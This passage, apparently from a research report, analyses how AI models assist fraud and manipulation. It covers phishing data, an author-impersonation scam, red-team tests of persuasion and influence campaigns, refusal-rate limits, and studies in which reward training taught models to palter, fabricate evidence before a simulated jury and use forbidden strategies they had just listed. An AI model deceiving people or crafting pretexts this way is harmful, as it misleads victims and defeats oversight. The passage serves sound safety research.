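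The security company DomainTools cites Verizon's 2025 report for an estimate that about 10% of malicious emails contained machine-written text, up from about 5% two years earlier. *Findings from the 2026 Verizon DBIR that should shape your defenses*, written by Decarne for an email security company, also reports a doubling, based on data that Anthropic shared with Verizon. It's unclear how Anthropic could have measured this, since it sees what its users write but not the emails people receive.

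Anyone who measures this share has to infer authorship from the text, and the answer depends heavily on the detector's mistakes. If a detector catches a fraction s of machine-written emails and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, then

true share = (measured share − f) / (s − f)

If a detector flags 10% of emails as machine-written, the true share depends on the detector's error rates. To use illustrative rates, the true share is 6.7% if the detector catches 80% of machine-written emails and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, but 25% if it catches only 40% and never flags a human's email. A doubling of the measured share is more informative than the share before or after it, provided the detector stays equally good, but newer models may well be harder to detect. It is also debatable whether a scam worker's own message counts as machine-written after ChatGPT has translated it. Workers in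 the scam compounds mostly use messaging apps, which email filters don't scan.

Decarne adds that Verizon found no measurable increase in the success of phishing. This is weak evidence that models don't help attackers. If model-written emails succeed 1.8 times as often as others, roughly the effect of personalisation in Braunschweig, then an increase in their share from 5% to 10% would raise overall success by only about 4%. Phishing would go from 16% of breaches to about 16.5%, which would be hard to notice among the year's other changes. And if models mainly let attackers send more emails, the success rate per email need not change.

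### An email from a famous author

In *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, Russ Poldrack (2026), a psychologist at Stanford University, describes a scam he recorded as it happened. On 6 October 2026, he received an email that appeared to come from David Epstein, a bestselling nonfiction author, and praised one of Poldrack's books.

| Claim | Status | How Poldrack could check it |
|---|---|---|
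| David Epstein is a successful author | True | Common knowledge |
| The book teaches statistics in two programming languages | True | He wrote it |
| Epstein had read the book and kept thinking about it | No known basis | Ask Epstein |
| The sender was Epstein | False | Ask Epstein's office |

The email opened with "Hi, Poldrack" and came from a Gmail address, but it made enough sense that Poldrack replied within two hours, in case it was real. Over the next day the sender answered each of his replies at length. By the third message he was fairly sure a model was writing, so he contacted Epstein's office, which confirmed that Epstein hadn't written the emails and said many other authors had received similar ones.

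When Poldrack asked Claude to examine the exchange, it pointed to the greeting, to praise that read like the book's back cover, and to replies that flattered him, took up his points in order and ended with a question. It also pointed out that the emails contained nothing that only Epstein could have written. No false detail gave the sender away, and the accurate details were not evidence of who was writing, because any impostor could find them on the publisher's page.

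An invented private detail, such as an unpublished project of Epstein's, might have made the emails more convincing, since Poldrack would have had no quick way to check it. This is one of the few situations in which inventing details could help an impersonator, because Poldrack didn't know Epstein. It would be riskier with one of Epstein's friends.

Claude also suggested that Poldrack test the sender by mentioning a made-up chapter of one of Epstein's books. The real author would correct him, whereas a model might agree and invent details. Poldrack preferred to ask the sender directly whether there was something he could do for them.

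The evidence that a model was involved is weaker than the evidence of impersonation. Poldrack already suspected a model when he asked Claude for its opinion, and people also write flattering, repetitive emails. Claude said its list of signs wasn't proof, and it couldn't tell whether a model was running the exchange or a person was using one to write the replies. The phone call to Alex's colleague and the message to Epstein's office work equally well in either case, because they check who is asking rather than how the text sounds.

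### Faster and cheaper, but not new

Impersonating a famous person is an old technique, and most of the AI-assisted attacks that Verizon studied were also familiar. Munera explains that less skilled attackers can now work to a higher standard, while established groups run the same campaigns faster and in more languages. Any novelty comes from how attackers link the stages of an attack, or from letting an AI agent choose the targets.

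However, this judgement covers cyberattacks in general, many of which exploit faulty software without deceiving anyone. The data on Claude users also ends in February 2026, so it doesn't cover what attackers have done with newer models.

Familiar attacks can still do more harm than before. If Herley is right about cost, a familiar fraud becomes profitable against new groups of people once each attempt is cheap enough. Cheaper attempts also let attackers be more persistent. If a warning to staff wears off within weeks, as it seemed to in the Dutch telephone experiment, an attacker who tries every week will eventually reach staff who are no longer on guard.

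## Red-team tests of what models can and will do

Reports of real fraud come too late to help a company decide whether to release a model, so developers run red-team tests, in which people or programs play the attacker and try to elicit harmful behaviour under controlled conditions. Some tests measure capability (whether a model can deceive someone if it tries). Others measure propensity (whether it deceives people without being told to) or compliance (whether it agrees to deceive people when asked).

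A model's capability to deceive can differ from its propensity to do so. A model might be able to write the fake notice about Alex's scheduling workspace but refuse when someone asks for it. The same model, told only to get as many staff as possible to sign in to a new workspace, might still invent a remark by Taylor. An attacker who runs a model without safeguards needs only the capability, whereas a shop that puts a sales assistant on its website should worry mainly about propensity.

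### Nine experiments on manipulation

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.0 models chat with volunteers and try to persuade them of false answers to factual questions. The models had little success. That result is now largely outdated, because a year later Claude 3.5 Sonnet misled quiz takers more often than paid human persuaders did.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe a much larger set of tests by the same company. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, investment and health. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Deception is one form of it, but a truthful appeal to guilt can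 also count.

Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to give their opinion on a real policy question, divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two invented food supplements. A third of them then turned over six cards with written arguments that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while it followed secret instructions to argue for one side. The instructions also required specific manipulative techniques in half of these chats, and prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant in the other half.

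Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. The table shows percentages calculated from the published counts. "Stronger opinion" means that people who started out neutral or on the favoured side moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it. "Switched sides" covers people who started on the other side.

| Outcome | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
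|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: stronger opinion | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: stronger opinion | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Investment: staked part of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
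| Health: stronger opinion | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both versions of the model changed opinions on policy and investment significantly more than the cards did. They also got more people to sign a petition and to stake money on their investment plan, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. On health, the version that was told not to deceive strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did, and neither version had a clear effect on what people did.

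Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective on investment and least effective on health. That ranking depends heavily on the cards used for comparison. When told to manipulate, the model strengthened 49% of opinions on investment, 56% on policy and 59% on health, which is the reverse order. Investment ranks first because its cards strengthened only 17% of opinions, compared with 58% for the health cards. The researchers suggest that the health cards may have been more appealing because they looked like focus group reviews.

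A chat also differs from a set of cards in ways unrelated to manipulation, because the model could answer questions, respond to doubts and make more than six points. Comparing the chat with the cards shows what a determined persuader gains from a conversation. Measuring what manipulation adds requires comparing the two versions of the model.

### Whether more manipulation had more effect

To count manipulation attempts, the researchers had another language model look for eight cues in the policy conversations:

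- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning a group of outsiders
- raising doubts about other people or institutions
- raising doubts about the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one manipulative cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when its instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they told it not to deceive. The lower figure measures the model's propensity to manipulate when it already has a side to argue. In simulated conversations, where a second model played the participant, the figures were 64.5% and 22.3%. When the model's only task was to help the simulated participant decide, the rate was 1.9%. So a model may seldom manipulate people as a neutral adviser but manipulate them much more often when given a sales target.

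The model told to manipulate produced more than three times as many responses with manipulative cues as the version without that instruction, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Among people who started on the other side, 49% switched with the manipulative version and 46% with the non-manipulative one. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3 to +10 percentage points, which rules out a large benefit from manipulation but not a modest one.

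The manipulative version did significantly better on three of the other eight outcomes: stronger opinions on investment, and both measures of opinion on health. The largest gap was on health, where 55% switched sides compared with 41%. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues produced this gap. Participants in the health experiments also found the manipulative version more knowledgeable (3.3 versus 2.8 out of 5) and more helpful (3.2 versus 2.7), so it may simply have been better to talk to. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information it had been given, which would make its conversation dull.

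In the policy conversations, people changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show whether any of the cues changed people's minds. The model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped. The researchers also tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

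The counts are uncertain too. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set. In a small check, its agreement with experts was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This much miscounting could hide a real link between cues and effects.

The results fit the earlier finding that a persuader loses little by staying accurate when plenty of true material is available. But they are weaker evidence about falsehood than the experiments on conspiracy theories, because some of the cues don't require lying. False promises and false urgency are deceptive by definition, but a model can make someone feel guilty using only facts.

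Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health they were more likely to act as the model wished, although their opinions strengthened less often. Belief and action came apart in the petition experiments as well, so a company that measured only opinions might misjudge the risk. (The policies and payments differed between countries, which may explain part of the gap.)

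The outcome most relevant to fraud is probably the investment stake, where real money seemed to be at risk. About 10 more people in every 100 staked part of a bonus of about a dollar after talking to the manipulative version than after reading the cards. But participants knew they were using an experimental AI service, and the researchers didn't test whether the model could help a person write deceptive messages. These experiments, like the earlier ones on persuasion, involved no impersonation.

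### Influence campaigns with simulated targets

Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of whether the model could run a covert political campaign on social media. The model can open accounts, post and track results over several weeks on simulated platforms, which ban accounts and limit posting. In one scenario it tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other to inflame divisions within a country.

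Anthropic ran this test on "helpful-only" versions, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests, to find out what the models could do if they cooperated. Each score is out of 32 and is the median of eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

| Model (helpful-only version) | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
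| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The fully trained versions refused both tasks, so testing only those versions would have shown no difference between models with very different underlying abilities.

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive. The model's score was close to the maximum, so the test can no longer distinguish a model just below the threshold from one well above it. Claude also played the people the model tried to influence, and a simulation can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or still hold a changed belief weeks later.

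The scale seems to leave little room to distinguish models near the top. Anthropic had earlier judged the helpful-only version of Opus 5 well below the ability to run such an operation on its own, yet in one scenario it scored only 2.5 points below Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model's helpful-only version between the two. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, and Mowshowitz's review of its system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), again has a section on malicious influence campaigns.

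To reach the upper threshold, a model must be able to build relationships and exploit trust without help. Long frauds require the same skills, though a fraudster usually works on one person at a time and a political campaign addresses a crowd. In the week-long texting experiment, a much older Claude model won more trust from human participants than novice human partners did. That experiment was far too small to settle what Mythos 5.1 could do, but it suggests that the missing test of these skills is possible and that a high score wouldn't be surprising.

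### Where companies set their thresholds

The largest developers have safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the dangerous abilities a company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The developers disagree about whether these frameworks should cover persuasion.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous behaviour. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and a lower risk in every other category. It dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

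Before that change, OpenAI used a test called MakeMePay, which resembled fraud more closely than the influence campaigns do. In it, one model plays a con artist who tries to talk another model into giving it money. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, got money more often than OpenAI's earlier models, partly by asking for only a few dollars. A model giving away imaginary money may not behave like a person with real savings, so the test is better for comparing models than for estimating harm.

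Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Google first published some results of the manipulation experiments in its reports on Gemini 3 Pro, which it judged to be below the threshold.

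Anthropic defines two levels of capability for influence campaigns. A model reaches the lower level if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach the upper level, it must be able to run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, choose its targets systematically, and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

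Neither Google's threshold nor Anthropic's is well suited to ordinary fraud. Each victim of a phishing campaign suffers a limited loss, and the fraudster only has to mislead them about who is writing. A scam operation also has plenty of human oversight. A model could stay below all of these levels and still be very useful for translating scripts, researching targets and keeping dozens of conversations going. OpenAI's choice to handle such misuse by investigating accounts therefore makes some sense, but it depends on the company noticing the fraud, and outsiders can't check beforehand how much a new model would help.

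### Phishing emails for older volunteers

In 2025 Heiding and colleagues worked with the news agency Reuters to test whether chatbots would write phishing emails and whether people would fall for them. They got several popular chatbots to write such emails and sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link.

Because the test included so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. It had no emails written by people, so it can't show whether the chatbots gave an attacker any advantage. Emails from Meta AI, Grok and Claude drew clicks, while those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none, but each chatbot wrote only one or a few of the nine emails. In the large university trial, the story in an email mattered far more than who wrote it, so different stories could easily explain the differences between chatbots.

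The more important result is that these commercial chatbots produced usable emails at all, despite their companies' safeguards against this kind of use.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Refusal rates in system cards are usually high. Anthropic tested the model behind Mythos 5.1 on clearly harmful requests in 16 areas and seven languages, and 94.7% of its responses gave no harmful help. With the instructions Anthropic adds in its chat product, the figure rose to 99.5%. The model scored lower than the previous release, mostly because of its responses to questions about illegal drugs and, to a lesser extent, eating disorders and violence, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how it handles fraud.

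Refusal was less reliable when the model could act on a computer. Without Anthropic's additional safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its comparison, but it also helped most often with legitimate security work. A company can easily raise either of these rates by lowering the other, so a refusal rate means little without the share of harmless requests the model also refuses.

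Even a high harmless rate gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, a model with a harmless rate of 94.7% would give at least one harmful response in ten attempts 42% of the time, and a model with a rate of 99.5% would do so 5% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one request will usually refuse similar ones. An average of 94.7% could mean that the model nearly always refuses most requests and often fails on a few, so an attacker's chances would depend mainly on what they want.

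How much a single failure to refuse matters depends on the type of fraud. Someone who sends the same email to 10,000 people needs the model to comply only once. A romance scammer needs it to keep complying through hundreds of messages, any of which it could refuse to write. Refusals should therefore be more useful against long conversations than against bulk phishing, provided the model can detect the scam.

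Content filters often can't catch social engineering because the requests look harmless. Gressel and colleagues found that safeguards meant to make models disclose that they are AI failed at every major vendor tested, and that popular content filters flagged none of the romance-scam dialogues. The messages were mostly friendly conversation. A request to befriend someone contains nothing for a filter to flag, and neither does a request for a polite notice about a scheduling workspace.

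Each lie in a pretext can look just as trivial. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to say something it knew was false if it judged the harm to be low. It would probably judge the harm of claiming that Taylor mentioned a records pilot to be low, since the harm comes from the rest of the plan, which the model may never see.

A model can also refuse and still help. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user wanted a scene for a novel in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote the scene but sensibly left out the script of the call, explaining that it would work equally well outside the novel. In another case, the user wanted a list of supporters with invented identities. The model declined several times, but its explanations described how someone could build such a list. A count of refusals would not distinguish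 between the two cases.

Anthropic has tried to capture some of this with a newer test of influence operations. A simulated user reveals the deceptive purpose gradually, often through ordinary work such as editing text or sorting posts, and partial help counts as a failure. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before finding out what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. A similar test for fraud would reveal more than a list of openly criminal requests, because most of the recorded ways scam workers use ChatGPT, such as translating and polishing text, don't require them to mention a crime.

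Finally, refusal rates apply only to models whose developers control access. No company can refuse a request to an open model that runs on the attacker's own computer, like the ones behind the Braunschweig emails. Refusals by commercial models, such as GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories when researchers told it to, can still keep attackers from using the most capable systems. How much that protects people depends on how much better those systems are at the task. An attacker would lose little when writing a generic phishing email, which a competent person can write about as well, but could lose much more when trying to keep up a convincing conversation for a month.

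## Whether training models to be truthful reduces the misuse

Truthfulness training seems to protect against harmful requests that look harmless. A model that would not deceive anyone would be of little use to a fraudster, even when it failed to recognise the fraud.

Whether this works depends on what "truthful" means. People use the word for three aims, which would affect the email to Alex differently.

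| Aim | Effect on the email to Alex |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: the model's statements match the facts | It gets Taylor's name and the records pilot right |
| Honesty: the model doesn't assert what it takes to be false | It leaves out Taylor's remark if it has information that Taylor never made it |
| Refusing to help others deceive | It won't write for a stranger posing as a colleague, even if every sentence is true |

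Truthfulness training covers accuracy and honesty. Accuracy improves an attacker's email, and honesty deprives him of a detail he could do without. Only a refusal to help stops the attack, and developers use refusal training for that.

### Knowing the truth and telling it

Many earlier tests of honesty measured accuracy, so a model that knew more looked more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured the two separately with about 1,500 examples. They first asked neutral questions about a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. Then they gave the model a task that conflicted with the truth, such as writing a press statement. They defined a model as inaccurate if its belief is false, and as lying if it says something contrary to its belief so that someone will accept it, so a model that sincerely gives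 the wrong poverty rate is inaccurate but honest.

Among the ten models listed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of examples (27%) and Grok 2 in the largest (63%). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

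Part of the fall in honesty may come from how the test works. It counts a lie only when a model contradicts a belief it holds consistently, and larger models gave consistent answers more often, so more of their answers could be counted as lies. But nothing in the results suggests that honesty improves by itself as models learn more.

Confusion also doesn't seem to fully explain the lies. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement was true, its answers matched the test's result in 83.6% of cases.

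A high score on this test would offer little assurance that a model won't write pretexts. The test counts explicit falsehoods but not misleading omissions, so a model that misleads people using only true statements could get a perfect score. It also can't count an invented remark by Taylor as a lie if the model has no belief about what Taylor said, and a model has no beliefs about most of the private details in a pretext.

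The test also mixes honesty with willingness to help. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the test's six kinds of pressure, including requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and to produce disinformation. A model that writes a false press statement because a user asked for one counts as lying, even though it may not have misled the user.

Two simple remedies for lying helped somewhat. Placing an instruction to be honest ahead of the other instructions raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%. Shifting the models' internal activity towards patterns associated with honesty raised them by 6.6% and 13.1%. Neither came close to eliminating lies, and an attacker who runs his own copy of a model can leave both out.

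### Text written for someone else

A user who asks a model for an email to Alex knows what the email is for, so the model doesn't deceive the user by writing it. Developers therefore need a separate rule for text that a user will send to someone else.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has strict rules on honesty towards users: Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes, and shouldn't create false impressions even through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". These rules cover paltering, which the benchmark does not. But they "solely pertain to Claude's own assertions". Claude can write a persuasive essay or play a role without breaking them, because both sides know that it isn't giving its own view.

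Whether Claude may help a user deceive a third person is instead a question of avoiding harm. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether the user could easily get the same help elsewhere. Harm Claude causes directly is generally considered worse than harm someone else causes with its help.

The same lie can fall under different rules depending on how the fraudster sets up the conversation. If he connects Claude directly to a victim, the victim is a user, and the company's rules forbid Claude to "claim to be human when directly and sincerely asked". If he pastes the victim's messages into a chat and asks for a reply to send, the victim is a third party, and Claude has to judge the harm. Workers in the scam compounds used ChatGPT this second way.

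There are good reasons to treat text Claude writes for someone else differently from its own statements. A ban on writing anything false for someone else would rule out novels, practice negotiations and the fake emails that companies use to train their staff. But Claude still has the problem of recognising when a harmless-looking request is part of a fraud.

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine the same borderline request coming from 1,000 users. Its example is a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, which most people would ask out of curiosity or for safety. If 1,000 people asked for a notice about a new scheduling workspace, nearly all would presumably be moving a workspace. Helping is the right policy for such a request, even though it will sometimes help a fraudster.

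OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a similar document, also treats accuracy and misuse separately. It classes factual mistakes as "execution errors", and harm the assistant causes by "simply following user or developer instructions" as "harmful instructions". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) likewise lists honesty and factuality as separate parts of the default behaviour OpenAI wants.

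OpenAI also points out that when a developer builds an application on one of its models, the model can't determine whether anyone besides the developer will read its output, or how that output relates to what the person sees. A reply to a romance scam victim and a line of dialogue for a game may look identical within the conversation.

### Training that rewards persuasion

Whatever developers write in such documents, their models also learn from rewards, some of which unintentionally favour deception. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration. Small models were trained to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with rewards that imitated human approval. After this training, people with a few minutes to check the models' work approved it 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more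 often correct.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. A detection method that almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to misbehave did no better than chance on these models.

Liang and colleagues got a similar result when they rewarded shopping assistants for pleasing customers. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, but paltering increased by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. Even without this training, asking models to reason before they answered led to more paltering, and asking them to serve both a customer and a company with a different interest increased every kind of misleading statement the researchers measured. A fraudster's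 instructions create an extreme version of that conflict of interest.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) emphasises the danger but provides evidence against the view, sometimes drawn from these results, that deception is what makes models persuasive. El and Zou trained two small open models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. One method trained the model on the messages the audience preferred, and the other also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The table gives their results for sales pitches.

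| Model and training | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Pitches misrepresenting the product, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28%, 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91%, 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91%, 1.27% |

Misrepresentation increased in every row, but sales didn't rise in proportion. Qwen had the larger increases in misrepresentation and sold almost nothing extra, while Llama won clearly more comparisons with only slightly more misrepresentation. In a test with people, the trained Llama model in the second row won 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Three more misleading pitches per thousand can't account for that margin, so most of the improvement must have come from something else in the writing.

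The relative increases also sound larger than the absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. It fell in Llama's posts, from 7.78% to 6.64% or 5.53% depending on the method. Still, misleading content became more common in most of the tests, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

### Lying to a simulated jury

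Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, made falsehoods easier to count by giving the persuader a fixed list of facts. Their experiment uses criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small open model plays the prosecutor. It receives a list of the evidence in the case and has three rounds to convince a juror, played by another model. After each round, the juror estimates the probability that the defendant is guilty.

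The researchers used two kinds of juror, a neutral one that starts at 50% and a stubborn one that starts at 10%. They trained the prosecutor on 1,121 cases with a reward based on how far the juror's probability rose, plus a small bonus for answering in the correct format. The reward had no term for lying, but they instructed the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. They tested the prosecutor on another 100 cases.

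| Against the stubborn juror | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability of guilt, before training | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Rise in probability of guilt, after 100 training steps | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The trained prosecutors raised the juror's certainty from 10% to about 96% on average. During training, fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. The number of different improper strategies per case, which included distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe, also rose by more than 25%.

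Training against a sceptical audience led to more fabrication. Qwen3-4B fabricated something in 73% of cases after training against the neutral juror and in nearly all cases after training against the stubborn one. The models also invented substantially more in tasks they hadn't trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and a patient to change their diet.

One trained prosecutor told the court about a handwritten note and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and no court before 1914 could have seen surveillance video. A human juror would have noticed, but the simulated juror had been told that everything the prosecutor revealed was true, though it might leave evidence out, so the juror had almost no reason to object.

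This instruction limits what the experiment can show about fraud. In the earlier calculation about contradicted details, inventing freely carried no penalty when nobody could check, and the simulated court is close to that situation. The results show that a model rewarded only for persuasion will lie to an audience that can't catch it. If the people giving the rewards could have looked things up, the model might have learned to use its real evidence more carefully.

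Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 arguments and adjusted for the difficulty of each case. The strategies most strongly associated with success included false information, distorted evidence and pressure on the juror's belief, but also logical argument and presenting a key fact early as a reference point. The reward didn't depend on which of these strategies a model used, so training could favour whichever a small model learned most easily.

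### Deception or hallucination

An invented fact could be a deliberate deception or a hallucination that the model mistakes for part of the record. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each prosecutor before, halfway through and at the end of training. They then asked versions of the same model from all three stages whether each claim was a fact about the case.

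The researchers asked the model in two ways whether its claim was true. In the first, they showed it the evidence and the claim outside the trial. In the second, they returned it to its role at the point just before it made the claim, and a judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer. They counted the original fabrication as deception if the model recognised the claim as false, and as hallucination if it accepted the claim.

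Claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false. But models got worse at recognising any given set of fabrications as training went on, and they made more mistakes in their role than outside it. The researchers conclude that fabrication came partly from deception and partly from hallucination.

The second conclusion is less certain. All the claims in this test were false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would appear to have lost the ability to recognise fabrications. Mistakes the model makes while playing its role are even harder to interpret, because a model that has argued for a conviction throughout the trial may also lie to the judge, and the test would count that lie as a hallucination.

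The shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained had mostly stopped reporting the truth without becoming less able to identify it. If both findings are right, rewarding persuasion can make a model less likely to report the truth and, in some cases, less able to identify it. Improving a model's ability to identify the truth would therefore address only part of the problem.

### Which remedies worked

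To test whether truthfulness training reduces misuse, Wei and colleagues trained the models acting as prosecutors to recognise fabrications while they learned to persuade. The training examples included real evidence, reworded evidence, evidence with one detail changed, and evidence the models had invented. The models became almost perfect at recognising their own inventions, but used nearly as many improper strategies as before.

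Explaining the rules had a small effect that didn't last. Before any training, a prompt that defined the permitted and forbidden persuasion strategies reduced improper ones by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one. Adding 614 clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, increased the reductions to 45.1% and 16.4%. When the researchers then rewarded persuasion alone, the models quickly went back to improper strategies. Some listed the forbidden strategies in their reasoning and then used them in their arguments.

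Penalties worked better. For each improper strategy in a case, the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward, a large amount given that the greatest possible gain from persuasion is 0.9. The table shows the changes after 200 training steps for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in that order.

| Method | Improper strategies | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and penalties | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
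| Guidance, clean examples and penalties | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

The combination did best on both measures. With it, the small models balanced persuasion and propriety about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. But the better behaviour came with a smaller gain in persuasion. Rewarding persuasion alone had raised the persuasive effect by 76% and 132%, though from a different starting prompt. An honest company might accept the smaller gain, but a fraudster who trains his own model has no reason to.

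Most of the improvement came from less coercion. Strategies that distort the truth were harder to remove, which makes the penalties less promising as a way to prevent fabrication. The penalties also left the models no better at recognising fabrications. A model can thus learn to lie less without getting better at recognising what is false, or the reverse.

The reductions may be somewhat exaggerated, because the same model judged the arguments during training and in the final test. A prosecutor could have learned to write falsehoods that this judge misses. People who reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 cases, including some from models trained with penalties, agreed with 95% of them. This is reassuring, but they saw the judge's answer first, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

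Fraud would also pass some of these tests. The 31 permitted strategies include time pressure, appeals to fear or guilt, and framing a fact to emphasize only one side of it. A model could therefore write an urgent, one-sided message without using a forbidden strategy. The forbidden strategies do include speaking with the authority of an outside official, which is closer to pretexting.

The study used small models, although a version with 14 billion parameters behaved much like the others. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror instead also gave similar results. Neither check shows how people would have reacted, and unlike the model jurors, people can ask Taylor.

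### What an honest model would refuse to do

Truthfulness training is most likely to reduce misuse when the model itself has to lie in a conversation. The romance-baiting experiment relied on Claude to deny being an AI when asked, and a model that phones an office posing as an IT specialist has to lie about who is calling.

An honest model can also hinder someone who wants to spread a false story, because it may refuse to assert the story even if it doesn't recognise a crime. A truth constraint made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, partly because the model sometimes argued against them.

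This protection should be strongest in long frauds, where the victim has many chances to ask an awkward question. A determined operation could still have a person answer those questions. The dating-app studio already had real people handle video calls with users who had doubts. Relying on people to answer would make the fraud more expensive, since someone would have to watch thousands of conversations and step in at the right moment.

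Training a model to be truthful is much less likely to prevent misuse when an attacker needs only a single email than when the model has to carry on a conversation. The model doesn't have to make claims in its own voice or answer questions, and the attacker can edit the email before sending it.

### How accuracy can help the attacker

Truthfulness training also aims to make models accurate and to make them flag when they lack information, and both can be useful to a spear phisher. Suppose a story needs five details. The attacker's model has good information about three of them and none about the other two, and Alex has a 50% chance of being able to check each detail. As assumed earlier, the error rate is 0.02 for well-researched details and 0.9 for guesses.

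| What the model does about the two missing details | Chance that the story escapes contradiction |
|---|---|
| Invents them | 0.99³ × 0.55² = 29% |
| Leaves them out | 0.99³ = 97% |

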